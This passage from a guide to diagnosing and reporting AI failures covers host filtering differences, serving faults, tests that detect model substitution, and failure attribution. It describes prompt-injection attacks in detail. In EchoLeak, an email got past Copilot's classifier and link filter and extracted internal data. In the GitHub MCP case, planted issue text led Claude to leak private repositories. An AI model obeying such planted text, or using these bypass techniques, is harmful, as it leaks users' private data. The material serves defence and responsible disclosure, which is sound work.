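The large clouds also differ in their default filters. In 2025 Microsoft's cloud checked prompts and answers for the OpenAI models it hosted and blocked hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm that it rated medium severity or higher. Customers could change these thresholds but needed Microsoft's approval to turn the filters off. Amazon Bedrock's filters, called Guardrails, ran only if a customer set one up and applied it to requests. Google Cloud left its adjustable filters off for the newer Gemini models unless the customer set a threshold, but its filter against child sexual abuse material was always on.

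A developer who moved an app from Microsoft's cloud to Bedrock in 2025 could therefore lose a layer of filtering without noticing, and might then blame the new host's model for answers that the old host would have blocked. The reverse move could produce refusals that look like a change in the weights. Cloud providers change these defaults and vary them by model, so a report should give the setting on the day of the failure. Usually only the cloud customer can look it up. An outside tester has to ask the deployer or infer it from signs of filtering in the response.

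### Anthropic's three serving faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults. At the time, Anthropic offered Claude through its own API, Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, and ran it on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August; fix from 4 September, complete on Anthropic's platform and Vertex AI by 16 September and on Bedrock by 18 September | 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour (31 August); at most 0.18% on Bedrock; under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | All three |
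| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | Claude API only |
| Faulty selection of the next word | Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; possibly Opus 3, until 12 September, and some Sonnet 4 | Not published | Claude API only |

The routing fault sent some ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had configured for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could read a million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing, the distribution of requests among servers, sent many more there. About 30% of Claude Code users active in this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Routing was also "sticky", so a conversation that had reached a wrong server tended to stay on it, and some people had a bad experience for hours while others noticed nothing.

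A misconfiguration of the TPU servers caused the corrupted output. A performance optimisation sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that rarely fit, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error.

The fault in word selection arose in the step where Claude calculates a probability for every possible next token and picks one at random from the likeliest. On TPUs, some parts of this calculation ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit. This mismatch could change which token came out as likeliest, so the most probable token was sometimes excluded. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was fixed. Removing it exposed another bug, in a fast approximate method for finding the likeliest tokens. The method sometimes returned completely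 wrong results, but only for certain models and batch sizes, and the outcome could change if an engineer switched on debugging tools. Anthropic has since replaced it with an exact method, which is somewhat less efficient.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and still finishes the task. The company also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limit when engineers may read conversations that users have not submitted as feedback, so they often lacked the failing examples. User reports didn't help much at first because they came from several platforms with different symptoms and rates, and looked like random variation. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with that day's load-balancing change, because it seemed routine.

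A careful outsider would also have had trouble finding the fault. At a rate of 0.8%, a tester who opened 50 new conversations would have had about a one in three chance of reaching a wrong server at least once. On Bedrock, the chance would have been at most 9%. A tester who compared the two hosts this way in mid-August would most likely have found no fault in either.

Specific reports did help, and Anthropic credits examples of unexpected behaviour, descriptions of particular changes and patterns across different uses. After engineers found the selection bug in Haiku 3.5, they recognised its symptoms in complaints about Opus 3 and rolled back the change there too. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the addition of Opus 3 on 12 September. The engineers never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4 and rolled back the change there only as a precaution.

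Anthropic also says that it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Outsiders can't check this, though the dates of the faults fit the rise in complaints.

### A statistical test for two endpoints

Counting failures compares hosts only on the behaviour the tester already suspects. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests more broadly whether two endpoints produce the same mixture of answers. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect endpoint and to a reference, such as the published weights running on the tester's own machine, and collects several answers per prompt from each. To check for silent updates, the tester can instead use earlier answers from the same endpoint as the reference.

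The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, written k. The measure that worked best counts the positions at which both answers have the same token. The maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, then compares similarity within each group with similarity between the groups:

MMD(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two answers from the reference P, y and y′ are two answers from the endpoint Q, and E is the average over many pairs of answers to the same prompt. As an invented example, suppose two reference answers agree at 20% of positions on average, two endpoint answers at 22%, and a reference answer and an endpoint answer at 18%. The MMD is 0.20 + 0.22 − 2 × 0.18 = 0.06. If the reference and the endpoint served the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the MMD would be close to zero.

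A permutation test shows whether chance could explain an MMD of 0.06. The tester pools all the answers, splits them randomly into two new groups and recalculates the MMD, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the MMD is at least as large as the real one. If the endpoints are the same, it shouldn't matter which answer came from which, so the real MMD will look like the shuffled ones.

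In simulations with about ten answers per prompt and 25 prompts, the test detected altered models, such as quantized or watermarked ones, with a median power of 77.4%. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference. The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They compared each endpoint with Meta's weights at 32-bit and 16-bit precision and flagged it only if it differed from both. Eleven of the 31 (35%) did. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test and several of Amazon Bedrock's failed at least one, while those of Azure, Deepinfra and Together AI passed all their tests. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI and that the company did not see the results before publication.

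A flagged endpoint is different but not necessarily worse. Across pairs of endpoints, the MMD correlated only moderately with the difference in accuracy on programming tasks. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Its sample answers were still fluent, but they were more alike than they should have been, which could come from a lower temperature than the one requested. The test can't identify the cause, so it supports reporting that the endpoint behaves differently from the published weights, but not accusing the host of swapping the model.

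### Later work on substitution

Later researchers have mostly studied hosts that cheat, for example by answering some requests with a cheaper model. Cai and colleagues found several common checks unreliable. Asking a model what it is reveals at most its family, and a system prompt can make the answer false. Checking for identical text fails even when the model is set to always pick the most likely word. Over 100 questions, the answers from API services never fully matched those from a local copy. A tester should therefore not treat different wording as a sign of a different model.

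Cai and colleagues also found the MMD test weaker than Gao and colleagues had. It detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version. They saw two better options. Some APIs return log probabilities, the model's own scores for each token, which shift with even small changes to the weights, though hosts can withhold them. Special hardware can also certify what software and weights a server is running. This reduces total throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests, but the host has to agree to use it.

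*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a test that needs one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model, according to *DiFR* (2025). The tester ranks the API's answer among the local ones by the probability the model assigns to each. If the API and the local copy run the same model, the API's answers are spread evenly over the ranks across many prompts.

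Honest hosts complicate all these tests because they also differ from any single reference. Mei and colleagues therefore built 16 to 19 legitimate configurations for each test setting, including different temperatures, precisions, default system prompts and repetition penalties. Their method scores each answer by how many standard deviations more surprising it is under the claimed model than a typical answer. It then chooses the temperature that best fits the whole batch, since an honest host's settings tend to shift all its answers together. Finally, it counts the answers that still lie more than three standard deviations out and compares that count with the highest the legitimate configurations would normally produce.

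With 200 requests per audit, the method raised false alarms in at most 6.9% of audits for each of 26 ordinary honest endpoints. When a different model answered a tenth of the requests, the method detected the substitution in at least 69% of audits for 13 of 16 combinations of substitute model and test setting. The MMD and rank-based tests, recalibrated to tolerate the same honest variation, detected nothing at that substitution rate. Mei and colleagues adapted those tests themselves, so an independent comparison might find that they perform better.

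The method's failures are informative for anyone about to report a host. When the researchers left repetition penalties out of the collection, the method flagged the endpoint of the model's own developer in 27% of audits on short answers. On longer answers, it nearly always flagged a host that openly adds its own system prompt, although that host was running the right model. It could barely detect an earlier release of the same model, served from its developer's platform, in long answers at any of the rates they tried. The method also requires the weights, so nobody outside the company can use it on a closed model.

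*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports an audit that helps separate the causes, as it flagged a different base model 78% of the time and a slightly changed temperature only 8% of the time. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the MMD to an endpoint's choice of tools instead of its wording, which is closer to what matters in an agent. *KBF* (2026) ran its experiments through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many hosts, but fixed the host for each model and disabled automatic switching to another one. Any tester can take the same precaution. Without it, a comparison of "two hosts" may mix several.

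### Verifiers from model makers and benchmarkers

A model's maker can run a simpler check than outsiders can, because it knows how its model should behave. Moonshot's first tool sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the stop reasons and tool calls with those from Moonshot's own API, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Moonshot then compared hosts and found widespread differences between third-party and official APIs. It later released a broader tool, the Kimi Vendor Verifier, with its K2.6 model.

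The newer verifier first checks that the host enforces the required settings, and stops if the host doesn't. It then runs five benchmarks, each aimed at a particular kind of fault: a quick test of reading text in images, a harder test of image handling, long mathematics answers that expose errors in memory handling and quantization, tool calls, and a programming test that Moonshot has not published. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. That is reasonable for a host but too much for most people with a single bad answer, who can look for the host's published result instead. Moonshot says it will maintain a public ranking.

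OpenAI supplies a compatibility test with gpt-oss, and since August 2026 Artificial Analysis has published an Endpoint Accuracy Index. The index compares each host with a reference, Artificial Analysis's own installation of the official weights, on tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents. For gpt-oss-120b, a year after the first comparison, some endpoints still scored 22% on the tool-use test, while the reference scored 37%. Results for DeepSeek V4 Pro were more consistent, and most hosts matched the reference.

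Small gaps in such rankings deserve little weight. The mathematics competition in the 2025 comparison has 30 questions, so the difference between 93.3% and 90% is one question. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that gpt-oss scored between 74% and 80% on 198 science questions as the prompt and temperature changed, and that the differences were not statistically significant. Artificial Analysis counts a host as equal to the reference if its result falls within the reference's 95% confidence interval.

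Nearly all of these comparisons measure accuracy, which is a poor guide to safety behaviour. A model on a host with a perfect mathematics score might still refuse less, or follow more injected prompts, than its maker measured. The blogger Nils Durner made one of the few direct observations when he ran security evaluations of the smaller gpt-oss-20b on two combinations of hardware and serving software. The results sometimes differed by 10 percentage points or more. He changed the chip and the software together, so the cause is unknown, but a gap that large is reason enough to repeat a safety test on the host that customers use.

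### What a host needs, and when the model provider should get a copy

A host's engineers have to find the request in their logs and then make it fail again. The tester's record of the original failure covers most of what they need, but they also need the request number and the raw response. The raw response is more useful than a screenshot because it contains the stop reason and token counts, which can reveal a length cap or reduced reasoning effort. The report should state which content filter was active and give the same test's result on a reference, with the number of tries on both the host and the reference. For open weights, it should also give the revision of the model's files and the version of the serving software on the reference machine, so the host can rebuild that setup.

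Privacy rules may stop engineers from opening a conversation, so the reporter should submit it through the host's feedback button or say that staff may read it. A fault that should never happen, such as a Thai word in an English answer, is worth reporting after one sighting. A report that the model seems worse in general should include samples from before and after the change, and the date it seemed to begin.

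Often the host alone is enough. Only Microsoft could update the old software on Azure, and OpenAI could have done nothing about it in the weights. The model provider should also get a copy in these cases:

- The fault involves a file that the provider publishes, such as the chat template. Moonshot had to correct Kimi K2's template before every host could benefit.
- Several unrelated hosts show the same fault. They may share the provider's instructions or the same serving software, in which case the software's maintainers need the report too.
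- The provider writes or maintains part of the serving system. AWS operates Claude on Bedrock, but the routing fix of September 2025 was Anthropic's.
- The host's version is less safe than the reference. The provider's published safety results then don't describe what that host's customers are using, even if the provider can't force a change.

If a failure persists in a clean local copy of the model, as DeepSeek R1's steered answers did, the report should go to the provider from the start. Reporters can't run a closed model locally, so they can only compare hosts. If Claude fails at similar rates on Bedrock and on Anthropic's own API, a reporter should send Amazon and Anthropic the same figures, because an outsider can't distinguish a flaw in the shared weights from a serving fault on both platforms.

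## Checking the deployer's application, tools and permissions

If a failure appears in the app but not on any host or API that runs the same model with the app's prompt, the fault is most likely in the deployer's application. Faults there matter most when the model obeys a prompt injection. It is then often more useful to ask why a bad answer could do damage than why the model gave it.

### Assuming that the model obeys

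Microsoft (2025) calls prompt injection an inherent risk of language models and doesn't rely on blocking every attempt. It tries to design its products so that a successful injection doesn't harm customers. In *Defend against indirect prompt injection attacks*, it also advises other developers to expect some attacks to get through.

An investigator can use this assumption as a test by supposing that the model followed the hostile text completely, then looking for the missing control that let this cause harm. Five controls cover most cases.

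| Control | Question | How the furniture shop's chat could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | What could the model read? | It can look up every customer's orders, when it only needs those of the customer who is logged in |
| Tool access | What could it do? | It can issue refunds, although its job is to check orders |
| Network egress (the routes by which data can leave) | Where could it send data? | Its web tool opens any address |
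| Rendering | What does the display do with the answer? | The page loads images from any server, and an image's address can carry stolen data |
| Human approval | Who had to agree? | Nobody at the shop has to confirm a refund |

The shop can run this test without an attack. A programmer replaces the model with a short script that always returns the harmful output, such as a request for another customer's order, and checks how the application responds. If the application lets that output through, it would also let it through from a model that had been fooled.

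Outsiders can't replace the model, but they can use a test account to openly ask the chat to do what an attacker would want, such as display an image from their own web server. If that server logs a request, the page loads outside images. If it logs nothing, the result is weaker evidence, because the model may have declined to include the image.

Microsoft also separates defences that only make an attack less likely to succeed from those that guarantee a particular attack will fail. A classifier or a warning in the system prompt is the first kind, and an access rule in the code can be the second. If a classifier has an independent 99% chance of stopping each hostile email, an attacker who sends 300 still has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. A better classifier alone is therefore a poor fix for a flaw that could expose private data.

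Microsoft counts a successful injection as a vulnerability only when it affects the user's security, for example by sending data out or taking an action the user didn't intend. A report that only shows hidden text changing the wording of a summary may therefore lead to no action. The reporter should carry the attack through to its final effect, using invented data.

The test can miss cases where the harm is the text itself. If a planted review makes the shop's chat tell customers that a rival's table is safer, the five controls might not stop it. The shop would have to check which documents it retrieves and how heavily the model relies on them.

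### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their organisation's emails, files and chats. In January 2025 researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could steal this material by sending an employee one email. The attack, which they named EchoLeak, worked when the employee asked Copilot a question that made it retrieve the email. The employee didn't have to click anything.

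Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes a chain in which every link had to hold.

| Link in the chain | Safeguard | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The email reaches the model | A classifier that looks for injected instructions | The email read like a request to its human recipient and never mentioned AI |
| The model uses the email together with internal files | The employee's own access rights | Text from outside could direct the model to data from inside |
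| The answer contains a web address with the stolen data in it | A filter that removes outside links | The filter recognised one way of writing a link and missed others |
| The browser opens that address | A list of domains from which the page may load images | A Microsoft Teams service on the list would fetch other addresses on request |

The email also covered many topics users might ask about, which made Copilot more likely to retrieve it. It included a request that the reader not mention it, so Copilot's answer didn't reveal its source.

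If we assume the model will obey the attacker, the last two rows stand out. Copilot can't do its job without permission to read internal files, but it doesn't need to load images from a stranger's server. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that with only a link, the attacker would still have needed the employee to click. The security company Checkmarx quotes Google's explanation that Gemini never displays images from external addresses, so this route doesn't work there. Approved lists also need checking, because one service on Microsoft's list let the attacker get around it.

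The public record places the flaw in the application. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists Microsoft as the vendor and Microsoft 365 Copilot as the product, without a version number, and tags it as a service that only its vendor hosts. It doesn't mention the model, which Ravia identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Only Microsoft's rating assumed that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component.

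The category of weakness also changed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the copy held by Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists command injection. The current record uses a broader category, for software that fails to make text safe before another component uses it. That suits EchoLeak better, because the harm came from text passing from the email to the model and from the model to the browser.

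Microsoft has said little about the repair. In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025), a spokesperson said that the company had updated its products and that customers needed to do nothing. Reddy and Gujral report, at second hand, that Microsoft began stripping embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from outside content, and added options to restrict Copilot's use of outside communications. These changes are all in the application, and neither account mentions a change to GPT-4. Customers could not have made the repair themselves, since Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack.

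The repair took about five months even though Microsoft controlled every safeguard in the chain. Aim's chief technology officer, Adir Gruss, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April and found further problems in May. He attributed part of the delay to involving the right Microsoft teams and explaining a new kind of flaw to them. Aim waited for the full fix and published on 11 June. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

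Closing one route didn't end this type of leak. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier attack on the same product that also began with an email but required the user to click a link. Microsoft fixed it in July 2024. GCVE's *CVE-2025-59252* and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) came after EchoLeak, and both cover information disclosure through injected commands in Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft has also closed some Copilot reports without accepting them as vulnerabilities.

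Gruss thinks the root problem is that agents handle trusted and untrusted text in the same process, and that either the models or the applications could be redesigned to fix it. Ravia calls the weakness "LLM scope violation" and hopes this narrower category will help people build specific defences, much as the idea of a stack overflow did for ordinary software. Willison (2025) thinks the pattern is old and needs no new term. In a report, it is enough to describe plainly which outside text reached which internal data.

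### GitHub's MCP server and the user's access token

One company owned all the failed safeguards in EchoLeak. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (26 May 2025) disclosed a case in which the failed safeguards were spread across the user, GitHub and the maker of the agent software.

GitHub's MCP server lets an AI agent read and change software projects, called repositories, using the user's access token, a credential that determines what the agent can reach. Repositories can be public or private, and anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. Invariant planted instructions in an issue in a public test repository, then asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the repository's open issues. Claude read the instructions, collected information from the same user's private repositories, and put it in a proposed change to the public one, where anyone could see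 it. The leaked details included a salary and a plan to move to South America.

In its headline and opening lines, Invariant presents this as a vulnerability in GitHub's server. It later explains that the server's code is not at fault, that GitHub can't solve the problem alone, and that the fix must come at the level of the agent system. It recommends giving agents the least access they need, monitoring them, and allowing only one repository per session. It also sells software that can enforce that limit.

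flyingpenguin's *RBAC in a Bunny Costume* agrees that GitHub isn't to blame but rejects the word "vulnerability". On this view, the user made a mistake by giving the agent a token for every repository and by switching off the approval prompts or clicking through them unread. GitHub already offered fine-grained tokens that cover only selected repositories, so the user could have prevented the leak for free.

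The critic is right about the demonstration. If the token had covered only the public project, Claude could have followed the issue's instructions and still found nothing private to publish. So Invariant's claim that any agent using the server is affected is too broad. But a narrow token doesn't help a developer whose task involves both repositories, because the token would have to cover both. The one-repository rule works better in that case, since the developer can work on the two projects in separate sessions. That rule would be hard for GitHub's server to enforce on its own, because the server receives a series of requests that the token permits and can't easily detect that a stranger's text prompted them.

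Claude Desktop also asks for the user's approval before each tool call by default, but Invariant notes that many users choose "Always Allow". DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* adds that checking every call becomes tiring, and that approval protects only people who read the details. A control that users routinely switch off is weak evidence that the product is safe. A report to the maker of the agent software could reasonably ask it to require approval at least before the agent sends private data somewhere public.

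DevClass also reports that Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them stops the attack. One proposal for GitHub's server would remove most of the exposure to malicious instructions by showing the agent only text from people who already have permission to change the project. The filter would help, which qualifies Invariant's claim about what GitHub can do, but it would also hide most of the public's bug reports from the agent.

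Invariant's demonstration proves that the combination can leak. But Invariant gives no failure rate for Claude and no comparison with another model, so we can't tell how much a better model would have reduced the risk.

### The b3 benchmark and the model's share

To measure how much the model contributes to a flaw, a tester has to keep the application fixed and change only the model. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025) did this for 34 models in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, testing some both with and without reasoning. The security company Lakera developed their benchmark, b3, with the UK AI Security Institute and others.

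Each call an agent makes to its model contains everything the model needs for the next step, so Bazinska and colleagues saved single calls, which they named threat snapshots, instead of building whole agents. A snapshot records the text, the place where an attacker could insert something, and a rule that scores the result from 0 to 1 by how far the attack achieved its aim. For example, a snapshot might capture a coding assistant reading a file that an attacker has altered to make the assistant add a malicious package.

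The benchmark has ten such applications, each with three levels of defence. The first has a system prompt with minimal security instructions. The second has a more detailed prompt and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third is the first plus a check in which the same model judges the output. The attacks came from a game in which 947 people tried to break the applications, each playing against one of seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. Bazinska and colleagues selected the 210 strongest and ran every relevant attack five times at each level, giving 3,150 scored answers for each model and setting.

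The vulnerability score is an average of these results, and a lower score is better. Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning did best, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning and Haiku 4.5 without it. Reasoning made most models more secure, but it made very small ones such as GPT-5 nano less secure. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones in the same family. More capable models tended to do better, but the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th. The ranking also varied with the kind of attack, so the best model for chat may not be the best for an agent that calls tools.

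The best and worst models mostly stayed the same at all three levels of defence. This suggests that in these tests the prompt and the choice of model had fairly separate effects, unlike in the furniture shop's invented refund case.

Models with closed weights generally did better than those with open weights, but the closed models usually came with safety classifiers and the open ones ran without any, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the model from that of the classifiers. Bazinska and colleagues acknowledge this. The best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, still scored better (0.34) than GPT-5.1 without reasoning. Newer models may also have had an advantage because the players had developed their attacks against seven older ones. The ranking stayed stable when the researchers varied their selection of attacks, but every selection came from the same game.

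The scores don't predict how often a real product will leak. The researchers chose the 210 attacks, about 0.1% of those collected, because they worked. The benchmark doesn't test whether an application would retrieve the poisoned document or whether the application's permissions would prevent harm. It also covers only models from 2025.

A deployer can use the same method on a single flaw. It can find in its logs the exact text the model received just before the failure, and send that text 50 times to each of several models. If only the current model obeys the hostile instructions, the deployer should report the flaw to that model's provider. If all of them do, changing the model won't help much, and the deployer should focus on the five controls.

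### How far to trust automated attribution

Agent logs can run to more than a hundred steps, and developers increasingly ask a language model to find where things went wrong. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested how well this works. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents with different jobs work together, and asked three experts to mark the agent and step responsible.

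For each failure, the experts looked for the "decisive error", the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned it into a success. Finding this error is hard for people too. The experts spent about 84 hours in total, nearly half an hour per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels in the first round.

The models did much worse. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Giving the judge the whole log at once worked best for finding the agent, while showing it one step at a time usually worked best for finding the step. On logs of 93 steps or more, every method's accuracy at finding the exact step fell to nearly 0%. OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1, the strong reasoning models of the time, did not consistently do better than GPT-4o.

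Newer judges are only somewhat better. *DeFA* (2026) ran the step-by-step method on the same failures with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. The ranges below cover different kinds of system and, for GPT-4o, tests with and without the correct answer to the task.

| Method | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess (Zhang and colleagues) | 12% to 29% | 4% to 19% |
| GPT-4o, whole log at once (Zhang and colleagues) | 51% to 55% | 4% to 14% |
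| GPT-4o, one step at a time (Zhang and colleagues) | 26% to 35% | 7% to 26% |
| Three 2026 models, one step at a time (*DeFA*) | 41% to 47% | 22% to 27% |

The 2026 models reach about 60% accuracy if an answer within three steps of the right one counts as correct, which is good enough to tell a person where to start reading. Specialised methods do better than these simple ones, but *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) still finds that every method it compares identifies the agent at fault much more accurately than the step. In *Who Broke the System?* (2026), many predictions for a complex hand-built system missed by more than 30 steps.

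Correctly naming the faulty agent may not identify the layer at fault. All the agents in the 2025 collection ran on GPT-4o, so the agent's name doesn't show whether its prompt, its tools or the shared weights caused the mistake. Sometimes no agent is at fault, and a judge that must always name one will be wrong. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs of agents that use tools and set aside 12 because the agent's behaviour hadn't caused the failure.

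Larger collections have better labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro as a collection of 12,326 failures, each created by inserting one error into a successful run and kept only if the error changed the outcome. The cause of each failure is therefore known, although inserted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones. The files can also reveal where the errors are, so accuracy figures may be too high unless testers remove that information first, as *BLADE* (2026) did.

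Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make a more basic objection in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. Someone reading a finished log can see that a mistake came before a failure but can't tell whether it caused the failure. They want researchers to restore the agent's state at the suspect step, change only the suspected cause, and let the agent continue. Of the 41 papers on agent failures they reviewed, at most three did this with the same agent.

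Restoring the state exactly can be difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored each into five copies, with a fixed script in place of the model. The copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state had left out the position of the random number generator, and restoring that position removed every difference. The experiment involved no language model, so it doesn't show how much such errors would change a real agent's behaviour, but it is a reason to rerun the unchanged version first and check that the original failure returns.

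Automated judges are more useful for finding patterns across many failures than for diagnosing a single one. In the hand-built system that Zhang and colleagues studied, all three methods identified the agent that caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual logs. A deployer with hundreds of failures can use these methods to count failures by component and decide which component to examine first. For a single flaw, a person should check the suggested step and, where possible, rerun the agent from that step with one change. The report should say whether a person or a model identified the step and whether anyone reran the agent from there.

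## Choosing who receives the report

Often one organisation caused a flaw and another can limit the damage soonest, and neither may know which other products have the same problem. So after the tests, a reporter should work out separately who can stop the harm now, who can fix the cause, and who else is exposed.

The operator, the organisation that runs the affected product, can usually stop the harm soonest because it can switch off a tool, edit a prompt or take a chat offline the same day. The organisation that controls the faulty layer has to fix the cause. Anyone who uses the same weights, serving software or instructions may also be exposed, and the reporter can look for them by trying the same input on a few other products. Anthropic ran this check after Amazon's report on Fable 5, trying the reported tasks on models from OpenAI and Moonshot AI.

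### From a test result to a list of recipients

If one organisation controls every layer, it gets the only report. In other cases the reporter can work through these steps:

1. If data is leaking or a tool is doing damage, tell the operator at once and postpone further tests.
2. Name the organisation that controls each layer the tests haven't cleared, including whoever runs the model on a cloud service.
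3. Read each organisation's current rules before sending anything, because some programmes restrict what a participant may tell others.
4. Send each organisation its own report, with the results for its own product or layer, the number of tries, and a date by which an answer would be useful.
5. When one recipient announces a fix, repeat the original test on the other products.

| Finding | First recipient | Copies |
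|---|---|---|
| Private data is leaking, or a tool is doing damage | The operator, before any more tests | Others, once the layer is clear |
| Only the app fails | The deployer | The maker of a tool or agent framework, if its code is at fault |
| The app's prompt causes the failure in several models | Whoever wrote the prompt | Usually nobody |
| The failure needs both this prompt and this model | The deployer | The model provider, with all four counts |
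| One host fails and another doesn't | The host | The model provider, if it supplies a file or part of the serving system; the maintainers of shared serving software |
| Every host fails, or a clean local copy does | The model provider | The deployer of the app where the flaw appeared |
| A safety classifier blocks harmless requests or misses harmful ones | Whoever runs the classifier | The deployer, if its text triggered the block; the model provider, if its weights wrote a harmful answer |
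| Models from several providers fail | Each provider, separately | A coordinator, if there are too many for one person to handle |
| An altered copy of open weights fails and the original doesn't | Whoever altered it | Hosts and deployers that use the copy |
| The layer stays unknown | The operator | The model provider, if the bare API fails too; the host, if another host does better |

If the reporter can't identify the layer, the operator can run comparisons that an outsider can't. It can replay the logged conversation without its system prompt, look for a classifier's block in the raw response, and see which model answered. The reporter should list every test, including those that found nothing, and ask the operator for one specific comparison. If the operator still can't identify the layer after an agreed period, perhaps two weeks, the reporter can send the same report to the host and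 the model provider. If the report guesses at a layer, the recipient may test the wrong thing, find no fault and close the case.

### Three invented examples

In the furniture shop's refund case, most of the false promises came from the combination of model A and the shop's prompt. The shop can stop these today by deleting the instruction to be generous, so it gets the report first. The provider of model A should get a copy, because it could train the model to keep to a stated returns rule even when a prompt asks for generosity. Only the provider can reach the other businesses that may have given model A similar instructions. The provider needs all four counts and the wording of the prompt, so the reporter should ask the shop for permission to pass the prompt on. The provider of model B doesn't need a report, since the prompt's small effect on that model could easily be due to chance.

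Suppose a customer asks the same chat about a delivery, sees a stranger's address, and stops after that one sighting. The cause is still unknown. The application may have too much access to orders, a retrieved document may contain the address, or the host may have mixed up two conversations. The report should go first to the shop, which has the logs and can disable the order lookup within minutes. The shop needs the time and the session number but not another copy of the address. The host and the model provider could do little with a single sighting, and sending them the conversation would spread the stranger's data further. If the shop's logs show that its software asked only for the right customer's order, the report should go to the host next.

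In the third example, a researcher finds wording that makes a model from OpenAI and a model from Anthropic give detailed help with a biological weapon. It works through both APIs with no system prompt, so no deployer is involved. Each company should get a report about its own model. Businesses that build on the models should not get the wording, because they can't change the weights or the provider's classifiers, and every extra copy makes a leak more likely. The terms of the programme that receives the first report may restrict the researcher from telling the other company.

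### Which party to tell first when in doubt

*Building Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Mollett and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting a security flaw to the model provider first. The provider investigates and, if it has the authority to issue CVE numbers, assigns one. If it denies that the flaw is a security matter, the reporter can apply to the CVE Program directly. For harmful behaviour that isn't a security flaw, the paper proposes a similar route, with a neutral panel for disputes.

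The proposal by Sidhpurwala and colleagues makes sense for the models it concerns, which anyone can download. Someone who runs the weights at home has no host or deployer to report a flaw to, and the provider is the only party connected with every copy. Sidhpurwala and colleagues leave faults in the supporting software and the platform to the existing CVE process.

The same default often fails with a hosted product. OpenAI could not have fixed the list of approved image domains that let EchoLeak work, because the list belonged to Microsoft's application. Anthropic presumably has no record of a conversation on Amazon Bedrock. A provider that tests its model without the deployer's prompt may see almost no failures.

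*Building Trust* also gives a reason not to start with the provider. Sidhpurwala and colleagues define a vulnerability as a flaw in an AI system, not in a model, because a weakness matters only if an application uses the affected ability. Their example is a model that sometimes draws unsafe images, in an application that never uses it to make images. The deployer knows how its application uses the model, and the provider usually doesn't.

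Telling the operator first works better for most products, but it can fail. The operator may have no way to receive reports. It may patch its own prompt and consider the problem solved, while other products on the same model keep the flaw. It may also want the behaviour, as DeepSeek probably wanted R1's steered answers. A small business that receives a working jailbreak for weapons information can't repair the model and may not keep the report secure.

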